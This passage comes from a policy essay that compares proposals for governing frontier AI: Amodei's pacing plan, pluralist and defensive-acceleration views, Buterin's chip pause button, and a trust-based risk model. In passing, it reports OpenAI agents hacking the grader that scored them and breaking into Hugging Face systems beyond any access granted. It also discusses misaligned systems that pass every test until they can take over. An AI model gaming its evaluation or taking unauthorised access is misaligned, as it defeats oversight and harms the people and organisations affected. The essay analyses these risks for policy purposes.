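| A speed limit on self-improvement | A significantly more capable model can't help improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Planned a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks models that pass set levels of capability without matching safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

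The speed limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help or understanding, and the successor does the same. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but might soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose, for example, that the first new generation of AI takes six months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take just under 12 months, and no number of generations would take longer than 12. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, and did nothing in the meantime, ten generations would take about 39 months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would take about 16 months.

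The 90-day wait prevents the runaway in this example, but progress still speeds up, because the time between generations falls from six months to little more than three. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Companies could also keep working with their previous model while they waited, which would shorten the delay. The law would have to define "significantly more capable", or companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. Abecassis raised the same problem about red lines for sabotage.

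The fifth principle could be much stricter because it has no fixed time limit. The agency could keep blocking a model for as long as the company couldn't show adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, the method that MIRI and the designers of MAGIC chose, but it relies more on the agency's judgement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later. They expect companies to continue developing AI dangerously, with official approval.

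### Separate companies and a shared pace

Under this plan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still train their own models, choose their own research and compete for customers, but they would lose the final say over when a much more capable model was safe enough to train or use. Davidson wouldn't call this centralisation, though Scher might.

Amodei has reasons besides the race to the top for not wanting one company in charge. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warning that AI companies are a serious risk because they control large data centres, have the most expertise, and might influence many millions of users. His plan also limits how much it relies on trusting the government, since officials would have to follow a defined procedure to block a model. That matters to Anthropic, which is still fighting the Pentagon in court.

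On the day Part 2 appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also defended competition between companies and between countries as a check on concentrated power, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek az emberi kontroll* (2026). They proposed common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, partly so that cautious laboratories wouldn't fall behind. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. That is a reason to limit AI even if alignment turns out to be easy.

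Amodei wants a law because a voluntary slowdown fails if one company refuses to join. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delayed three models by six weeks each would lose about four months, enough to fall from first place to last. If every company had to wait, none would lose ground to the others. The voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September does not solve this problem.

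### The employees' letter and a cautious assessment

Before Amodei proposed his plan, employees at frontier companies had asked for ways to pace AI development. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed an open letter, whose text appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They warned that automated research might push AI beyond our ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a slower pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

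Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. One early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Employees chose whether to sign, so these shares don't measure opinion inside the companies. They do suggest a problem for the race to the top, because if researchers who worry about safety gather at Anthropic, fewer remain at other companies to press for change from inside.

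Fist and Khan assessed the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress. They found good evidence that AI was getting better at AI research, because the length of engineering tasks that models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In a simple METR forecast, AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI progress overall, because shortages of computing power or data could limit it. Progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might also fail to carry over to messier work.

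They still took the dangers of faster research seriously. It could let AI design new viruses before anyone had built defences, and could advance faster than the methods companies use to control their models. It could also concentrate power by widening the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release.

In their second article, Fist and colleagues defined pacing in two parts. Governments would identify thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is milder than Amodei's fifth principle, because it redirects a company's work without necessarily blocking it. Anthropic redirected some resources this way during its six-week delay. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees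 had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow.

Fist and colleagues were still unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, because the government might regulate badly. They wanted to develop the tools first and avoid rules that disadvantage cautious companies or countries. Someone who shares their uncertainty about how fast AI will advance can support the letter without supporting Amodei's law.

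### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

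Only the first of these reasons depends on whether other countries would stop too. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and MIRI disagree mostly about whether governments could reach and keep such an agreement; if he wouldn't, they disagree about alignment and what would be lost by delaying. Zvi presumes he wouldn't, and complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

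Amodei doubts that a worldwide pause would hold, because verifying it would be extremely difficult. He would rather extend the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and protecting models from theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him saying that strong controls plus careful domestic rules would give "the best of both worlds". His position has some tension, since export controls, like MIRI's halt, require governments to know where advanced chips are.

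Amodei argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits with China, but he also thinks a misaligned swarm could take over the internet within a year. His domestic rules might help if the swarm came from an American company, but the negotiations could come too late if it came from a Chinese one.

Neither government welcomed the September plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. China has reason to distrust a plan that asks for its cooperation while trying to keep it behind. Still, the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

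### Regulatory capture and self-interest

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI objects that a slower approach leads to the same disaster. This objection holds only if no amount of research on existing models will make superintelligence controllable. If research can help, a delay could reduce the risk even if it ends in superintelligence. Miotti and Amodei disagree more about what anyone can learn at a slower pace than about the companies' current pace.

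David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects from the other side. In a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed neither permission nor a new regulator. He added that customers and the threat of lawsuits already gave them reasons to make their models more reliable. When Part 2 appeared, he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his reasoning that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

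Amodei answers that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Whether a startup would be exempt therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold. He agrees with Sacks that companies should remain liable for harm, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. He seems right about the worst cases, because a lawsuit can't compensate anyone after a loss of control.

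Sacks's advice to just slow down works for the two leaders only if each trusts the other to do the same. If they agree to slow down together, they risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to limit output together. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the September essay as a request for a waiver, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says the result would be a cartel. The November plan largely avoids this problem because an agency would set the pace, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on one. But a shared delay would still tend to preserve the existing ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

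In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earned much less than the Anthropic employees they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's backers paid them equally well, they would be like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, have power because the law places them in banks. Part 2 partly answers this by calling for evaluators whom the government employs or licenses, although a licensed firm might still want to please the company that pays it.

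Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of Part 2 but noted that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. The fifth principle calls for almost the opposite. Amodei has promised to make the new principles one of his priorities, so Anthropic's response to a strong bill will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

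### Whether extra time would make AI safer

An unselfish plan would still fail if developers couldn't use the extra time to make their systems safer. Some evidence suggests AI could speed up that work. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which models achieved a 97 percent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar number of days. If such results carry over to frontier models, a year of pacing could produce much more safety research than a year would have in 2023.

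This supports Amodei's claim that the time is now worth having, but it is a single experiment on a problem where researchers could measure progress. Progress is much harder to measure on MIRI's main worry, a system that passes every test until it can take over.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such fixes may make a model harder to steal, but they don't change its goals.

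Developers who hand safety research to AI systems also have to trust the results. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. A model that did the same during a slowdown could make a poor safety method look good. On the other hand, the attack did little damage, and every company can now test for the same behaviour, which is how Amodei expects iteration to work.

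Nobody can predict how long it will take to find the next hidden fault, so a 60-to-90-day wait could end before anyone finds it. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency hold a model back for longer, but only if the agency knew which safeguards to ask for.

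## The case for many developers and stronger social defences

Amodei would keep several companies at the frontier but let a government agency slow them down. Competitive pluralists prefer open competition, backed by stronger social defences. Adam Thierer is a familiar kind of pluralist who opposes state control because he trusts markets to discover what works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour a similar policy because they expect AI to change society slowly. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, also favours a similar policy, even though he thinks AI could doom humanity.

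### Why AI may change society slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates several steps that forecasts of sudden change tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Computers can speed up the inventing, but the speed of the other steps depends on people and organisations. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they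 redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Products take longest to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero program needed only a few hours of playing against itself to master chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars gather better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers could safely expand testing only a little each round.

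This argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth but less reassuring about attacks, because a hacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce before using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

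Narayanan and Kapoor think of loss of control as a sequence in which AI becomes more capable, gains power over the world and then escapes human control. Alignment researchers mostly try to ensure that a powerful system would use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining that power, by giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and building in automatic cut-offs. They expect companies to do much of this out of self-interest, because the owner of a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

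This works only if people decide what an AI system can access. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained access that no organisation had chosen to give them, before anyone had judged them fit for important work.

### Resilience or restriction

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for a marketing campaign or a scam. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the scam whether or not AI wrote the email.

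They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If many products depend on the same few models, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of those products, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If those models leak, a society that relied on secrecy has no other protection. And if frontier AI stays inside a few companies, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

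In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. Inspectors could enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay proliferation by a few months at most.

This argument is strong against keeping a frontier model secret after someone has built it. It is weaker against MIRI's proposed halt, because there is nothing new to copy if nobody trains a better model. MIRI would also answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that falling training costs make any control on chips less effective.

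Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. Other measures, such as encouraging competition and open-weight models, are riskier because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this risk, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But open release is the hardest measure to reverse, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

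Someone can support resilience without agreeing that AI is a normal technology. A RAND paper (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy. Its argument starts from the fact that experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it is.

### Rapid progress and automated research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit, STABL, to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this might remove the limits on how fast methods improve, but thought automation was more likely to increase gradually. STABL plans to test regularly for the automation of AI research and give early warning.

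Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, but they don't treat that as a reason to relax. If AI discovered many new drugs, for example, clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change.

Their first experiments also make them doubt that automated research has arrived. AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but when frontier agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This evidence is useful for judging whether AI can replace researchers, but less useful for judging how much it speeds up the researchers who use it. Amodei says this speedup has been happening since the summer.

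If AI progress speeds up and capable models keep spreading, society will need better defences but have less time to build them. Hospitals, schools and power companies will also have to buy, install and learn to use those defences. The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's position follows from their best argument, that organisations adopt new technology slowly. If that is right, organisations will adopt defensive technology slowly too, while attackers can use a new model the day it appears.

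### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for accelerating technologies that are more useful for protecting people than for attacking them, provided they don't also give more power to a central authority. He has promoted this idea, known as defensive acceleration, since 2023.

The technologies fall into four groups:

| Kind of defence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Better fortifications, solar power and batteries, the Starlink satellite network |
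| Biological | Air filters, rapid tests for new viruses, vaccines that hospitals can make locally |
| Cyber | Secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software works as intended |
| Information | Prediction markets, fact-checking by users, personal AI that warns of scams |

Buterin thinks free societies last only where defence is easy. Where attack is easier, people fight until someone strong enough imposes order, or a protector takes permanent control. He therefore rejects spreading powerful technology without regard to its use, which would leave people exposed to whoever attacks first. He also rejects centralised protection, because the authority in charge may be the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne.

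Buterin's division of technologies into offensive and defensive works well for an air filter, which is useless as a weapon, but less well for AI itself. In a later essay, he accepts that an AI system that finds software flaws would be dangerous if only attackers had it, but thinks it would favour defence if every developer could use it to fix flaws before releasing their software. Whether AI favours defence can therefore depend as much on who gets it first as on what it does.

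He would use liability law to encourage the defensive work. People who use AI would pay for the harm they cause, and if they couldn't afford to, the companies that develop it or offer it as a service would pay. He also suggests making the owners of computers or other equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and causes a catastrophe. If the July attack had caused a catastrophe, Hugging Face might have had to pay for letting OpenAI's agents in. That seems harsh on the victim, but it would give all companies, even those that have nothing to do with AI, a strong reason to improve their security.

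### A pluralist's pause button

*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) described Buterin as rejecting the view that anyone should slow or pause AI. Critics concerned with AI safety told him that his plan, defensive acceleration, might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could be only a few years away. He found this the most compelling objection. In January 2025 he responded that if liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

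Buterin suggests fitting industrial AI chips with a component that stops them unless they receive new signatures every week from three major international bodies. At least one of these would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's machines running while they shut down another's. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

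He designed the system this way largely because he thinks that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. He also objects to Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then force China to accept limits. If anyone has to limit computing power, he wants the limits to apply equally to everyone.

The design lets each of the three bodies stop industrial AI worldwide without giving any of them a powerful AI system of its own. This suits someone who fears concentrated power. The design would have little effect at first, though, because the many chips already in data centres lack the component. A government that wanted an exemption could also try to manufacture chips without it, though Buterin hopes that random inspections would catch this.

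Buterin calls the pause button a temporary stopgap, because within five years a laptop can probably do whatever takes a supercomputer today. If better algorithms doubled what developers can do with a given amount of computing power every six months, they would make up for a 90 percent cut in computing power in about 20 months and a 99 percent cut in about 40. The rate is invented, and a pause would probably slow work on algorithms as well, but the calculation shows why he wants something more permanent to be ready when the pause ends.

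By July, Buterin was more willing to slow AI development. He wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the best way to delay it.

This brings Buterin close to MIRI's proposal for an "off switch", since both plans depend on being able to stop the world's advanced chips. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, whereas Buterin thinks slowing technology can't work forever, because whoever cheats will get ahead. He would use the time gained to strengthen society's defences.

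### Whether defence can keep up

Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin all assume that defenders can keep up with attackers. MIRI is pessimistic about this because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to attack with than to defend against. It also expects companies to release highly capable open models by default, which would let many more people attempt an attack.

Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue more generally that destroying things is easier than building them, so people find a new technology's harmful uses first. Institutions then have to catch up, and Gabe and Shimi think society can no longer do this consistently. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions, but are more confident that it can be done in time.

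The pluralists' case is strongest in software security. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their reply to Thompson that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. The tools are free to download, and became a standard part of defence because programmers can run them on their own code before anyone attacks it. If both sides have the same tool, an attacker will mostly find flaws that a careful defender has already fixed.

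But many organisations aren't careful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may upset the balance for a time, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want governments to fund security testing for these organisations and pay outside experts who report flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the worry about biological weapons by pointing out that an attacker needs more than information. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI, although these controls are a form of nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models. This is a good answer for the near future, but it weakens as AI gets better at teaching the practical skills.

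Buterin would also make it harder for diseases to spread. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a simple boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would reduce it 18-fold, which is just about enough to stop measles, in which each case infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune.

The measures multiply like this only if everyone has all of them. Suppose that half of buildings have the cleaner air, half of people use the tests and half have the immune boost, with each half chosen at random. On average, spread then falls to 0.625 × 0.667 × 0.833 of its former level, or about 35 percent. That is slightly less than a threefold reduction, nowhere near enough to stop measles. Biological defence therefore depends heavily on the kind of wide, rapid adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor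 think is rare.

Buterin answers that critics assume attackers will have future technology while defenders have only today's. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI system covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin argues that if the most powerful AI can do that, the second most powerful can install filters and sensors in people's buildings. He adds that even partial defences might deter an AI system that already has a strong position in the world, since it would lose a lot if its attack failed. That may be true, but such defences wouldn't deter a terrorist with little to lose. Buterin concedes that his biological defences don't cover mirror life, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones.

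A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that people don't build defences in time even when they could. The commenter said that nobody had prepared an AI system to help people recover from AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in new defences. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this description of governments. They say resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

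The best answer to MIRI's worry about open models is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Toner. She agrees that trying to stop powerful models from spreading would be draconian and wouldn't work, but says the problem of misuse remains. Something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good graphics chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. A couple of years is probably enough to fix a lot of software but too short to put air filters in most of a country's buildings, so the pluralists' policy is much safer against cyberattacks than against engineered diseases.

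### Different views of misalignment, the same objection to one project

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and worry more about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy. They refuse to base policy on estimates of the probability of doom, because these are personal judgements that aren't based on similar past events or a precise model.

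They are optimistic mostly about the world around the model, and not about alignment techniques. They think training a model to refuse misuse will always be brittle, and they want safety to depend on it as little as possible. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although Buterin considers armed forces the main source of risk.

Buterin gives much more weight to catastrophe and supports alignment research, but he thinks it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope that it is aligned, because nobody else will be able to resist it if it isn't. Its political backers would also probably tie it closely to the military, which could make many alignment methods less effective. Buterin would rather strengthen people's defences than use global surveillance to stop every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack people. *Multipolar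 AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation will usually test its systems less thoroughly than a community of outsiders would.

A simple comparison shows when Buterin's argument works. Let *s* be the chance that a single project builds a misaligned system, and assume that nobody could then stop it. Let *m* be the chance that at least one of several developers builds such a system, and *h* the chance that society's defences hold against it. Having several developers is safer when

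*h* > 1 − *s*/*m*.

Suppose alignment has a 5 percent chance of failing with a single developer (*s*) and a 10 percent chance with several (*m*). Defences then have to work more than half the time for several developers to be the safer choice. The same threshold applies if *s* is 40 percent and *m* is 80 percent. Alignment is eight times as likely to fail in the second case, but the choice between one developer and several is the same, because it depends on the proportion by which a single project reduces the risk and on how well the defences work.

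Alignment difficulty can still affect *h*. Buterin expects people to defend themselves with AI systems almost as capable as the attacker. If alignment is so hard that most advanced systems are misaligned, people will have few they can rely on for defence.

His plan also depends on several developers staying close together in capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that made computing a hundred times more productive. Whoever found it first could use it to find the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over everything. The other developers would then be too far behind to protect anybody, unless someone had built the pause button and used it in time.

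## How trust in governments, companies and agreements sorts the positions

Buterin and MIRI both think AI could destroy humanity, but Buterin wants many developers at the frontier and MIRI wants none. Much of their disagreement comes from which institutions they trust.

The table compares nine positions. None of the people who hold them has published scores for trust, so the three trust columns are inferences from what each plan relies on.

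| Position | View of alignment | Trust in governments | Trust in companies | Trust in agreements | Preferred structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very hard, with one critical try | Enough to police a ban, not to build AI | Very low | Moderate, with inspections | Halt |
| Miotti | Very hard | Enough to pass and enforce a ban | Very low | Fairly high | Ban, perhaps a joint laboratory later |
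| MacAskill | Manageable around human level | Low for one alone, higher for several | Moderate | Moderate among democracies | Joint laboratory |
| Aschenbrenner | Solvable, given time | High for the United States | Low | Low until the US is winning | National project |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Very risky if AI automates its own research | Low, but expects self-interest | Low on security | Low without verification | Several developers, under threat of sabotage |
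| Davidson and Hadshar | Probably solvable | Higher as regulator than as owner | Low without rivals | Uncertain | Several regulated companies |
| Amodei | Solvable, given time and care | Moderate, if procedures bind it | Moderate, under law | Low with China for now | Several companies at a shared pace |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Catastrophe is speculative | Low as gatekeeper | Moderate, under competition | Low | Open competition |
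| Buterin | Serious risk | Low, especially for armed forces | Low for any dominant one | Moderate, if hardware enforces them | Many developers, with an emergency pause |

The alignment column is a poor predictor of the last column. The four most pessimistic positions on alignment lead to a halt, a ban, a standoff and many developers, while the more optimistic ones lead to every outcome except a halt. The trust columns are better predictors. Aschenbrenner, who trusts agreements the least and the US government the most, wants a national project, and nobody who distrusts a lone government supports such a project.

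This match looks stronger than it is, because anyone who infers people's trust from the plans they support will find that the two agree. People who changed their minds provide more independent evidence. MIRI was about as pessimistic about alignment in 2022 as in 2023, but in between it became more hopeful about governments and began to seek a halt. The alignment researcher who abandoned a draft post about a single American project did so after considering who would run it. MacAskill, however, became more hesitant about an international project partly because alignment began to look easier, so beliefs about alignment have some effect of their own.

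### Agreeing on the danger or on the structure

Hendrycks and MIRI both expect people to get only one chance to control AI that rapidly improves itself. MIRI thinks inspectors could enforce a ban, while Hendrycks and colleagues would rather rely on each state's fear of the others.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also have similar views on alignment. Both think researchers can learn to align powerful systems by studying weaker ones, given enough time, and both want the United States to stay ahead of China. But Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can keep secrets or give up an advantage, so he would put the government in charge. Amodei trusts officials less and would require them to follow a defined procedure.

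MacAskill's position on abuse is closest to that of his Forethought colleagues Davidson and Hadshar. All three are fairly hopeful about alignment and very worried about dictatorship, and they want someone outside a powerful project to be able to restrain it. MacAskill would rely on foreign governments with kill switches, while Davidson and Hadshar would rely on competing companies.

People can also support the same structure for nearly opposite reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition partly because they think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, while Buterin favours it because he thinks a dominant misaligned system would be impossible to resist. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, sides with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants people to use each other's AI systems to check one another.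 He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction, a risk that Buterin already takes seriously while still wanting many developers. Naam is an exception to the general pattern because his view of what a misaligned system could do largely determines which structure he wants.

Even people who share an institutional history can disagree. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percent. Yet in Shapira's interview *Michael Vassar (Ex-President of the Singularity Institute) Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, he calls the people trying to pause AI "bad people".

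### A worked example

A small model shows how two people with the same view of alignment can end up with different policies. All its numbers are invented. With *f* as the chance that alignment fails and *a* as the chance of abuse of power if it succeeds, the total risk of building AI has the same form as in the comparison of one Western project with several:

*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

Suppose a halt carries no risk if it holds, but if it collapses, the world races and faces a risk *r*. If the halt has a chance *h* of holding, the total risk is (1 − *h*)*r*.

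The pessimist sees a 90 percent chance that alignment fails with one project, 95 percent with several, because they would race, and 97 percent after a failed halt. The moderate puts these figures at 10, 20 and 50 percent. Both start with a 5 percent chance of abuse with a single project and 2 percent with several, and both give a halt a 50 percent chance of holding. The table shows what happens when only their trust changes.

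| Person | One project | Several projects | Halt | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90.5% | 95.1% | 48.5% | Halt |
| Pessimist, halt holds 5% of the time | 90.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% | One project |
| Moderate | 14.5% | 21.6% | 25% | One project |
| Moderate, 25% chance of abuse in one project | 32.5% | 21.6% | 25% | Several projects |
| Moderate, halt holds 80% of the time | 14.5% | 21.6% | 10% | Halt |

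Someone who thinks alignment is moderately difficult can support any of the three structures without changing their beliefs about alignment. A pessimist wants a halt unless it is almost certain to collapse, in which case they support a single project. This is roughly the argument for a careful national effort.

Beliefs about alignment still affect which kind of trust matters most. The pessimist prefers a halt over a single project once the halt has about a 7 percent chance of holding, while the moderate needs about 71 percent. The moderate is more sensitive to the risk of abuse. If the choice is only between one project and several, the moderate switches to several once the chance of abuse in the single project passes about 13 percent. The pessimist doesn't switch until it passes 51 percent, because the leaders of a single project would probably lose control of its AI and then have little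 power to abuse.

The model leaves out the harm from delay, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. If a long halt is considered as bad as a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the pessimist's score for a halt rises from 48.5 to 58.5 percent, but a halt remains the pessimist's best option by a wide margin. The moderate who expected a halt to hold 80 percent of the time now scores it at 26 percent and goes back to preferring one project.

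How bad a delay seems also depends on trust in the people who would later decide whether to resume. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget about its benefits for long. She compares the worry that it would never resume to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Amodei puts more weight on the benefits, so he would presumably count each year of delay as a greater loss.

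The model also sets the risk of abuse under a halt to zero, although the people enforcing the halt would have considerable power. It treats dictatorship and extinction as equally bad, which many people would reject. It leaves out the effect of one number on another. For instance, a national project that provoked Chinese sabotage would have less time for alignment, so *f* would rise.

### Companies and their promises

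American AI companies made their broadest joint promise on safety on 29 September 2026. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "AI" the same day. According to the news agency IANS, each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
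2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

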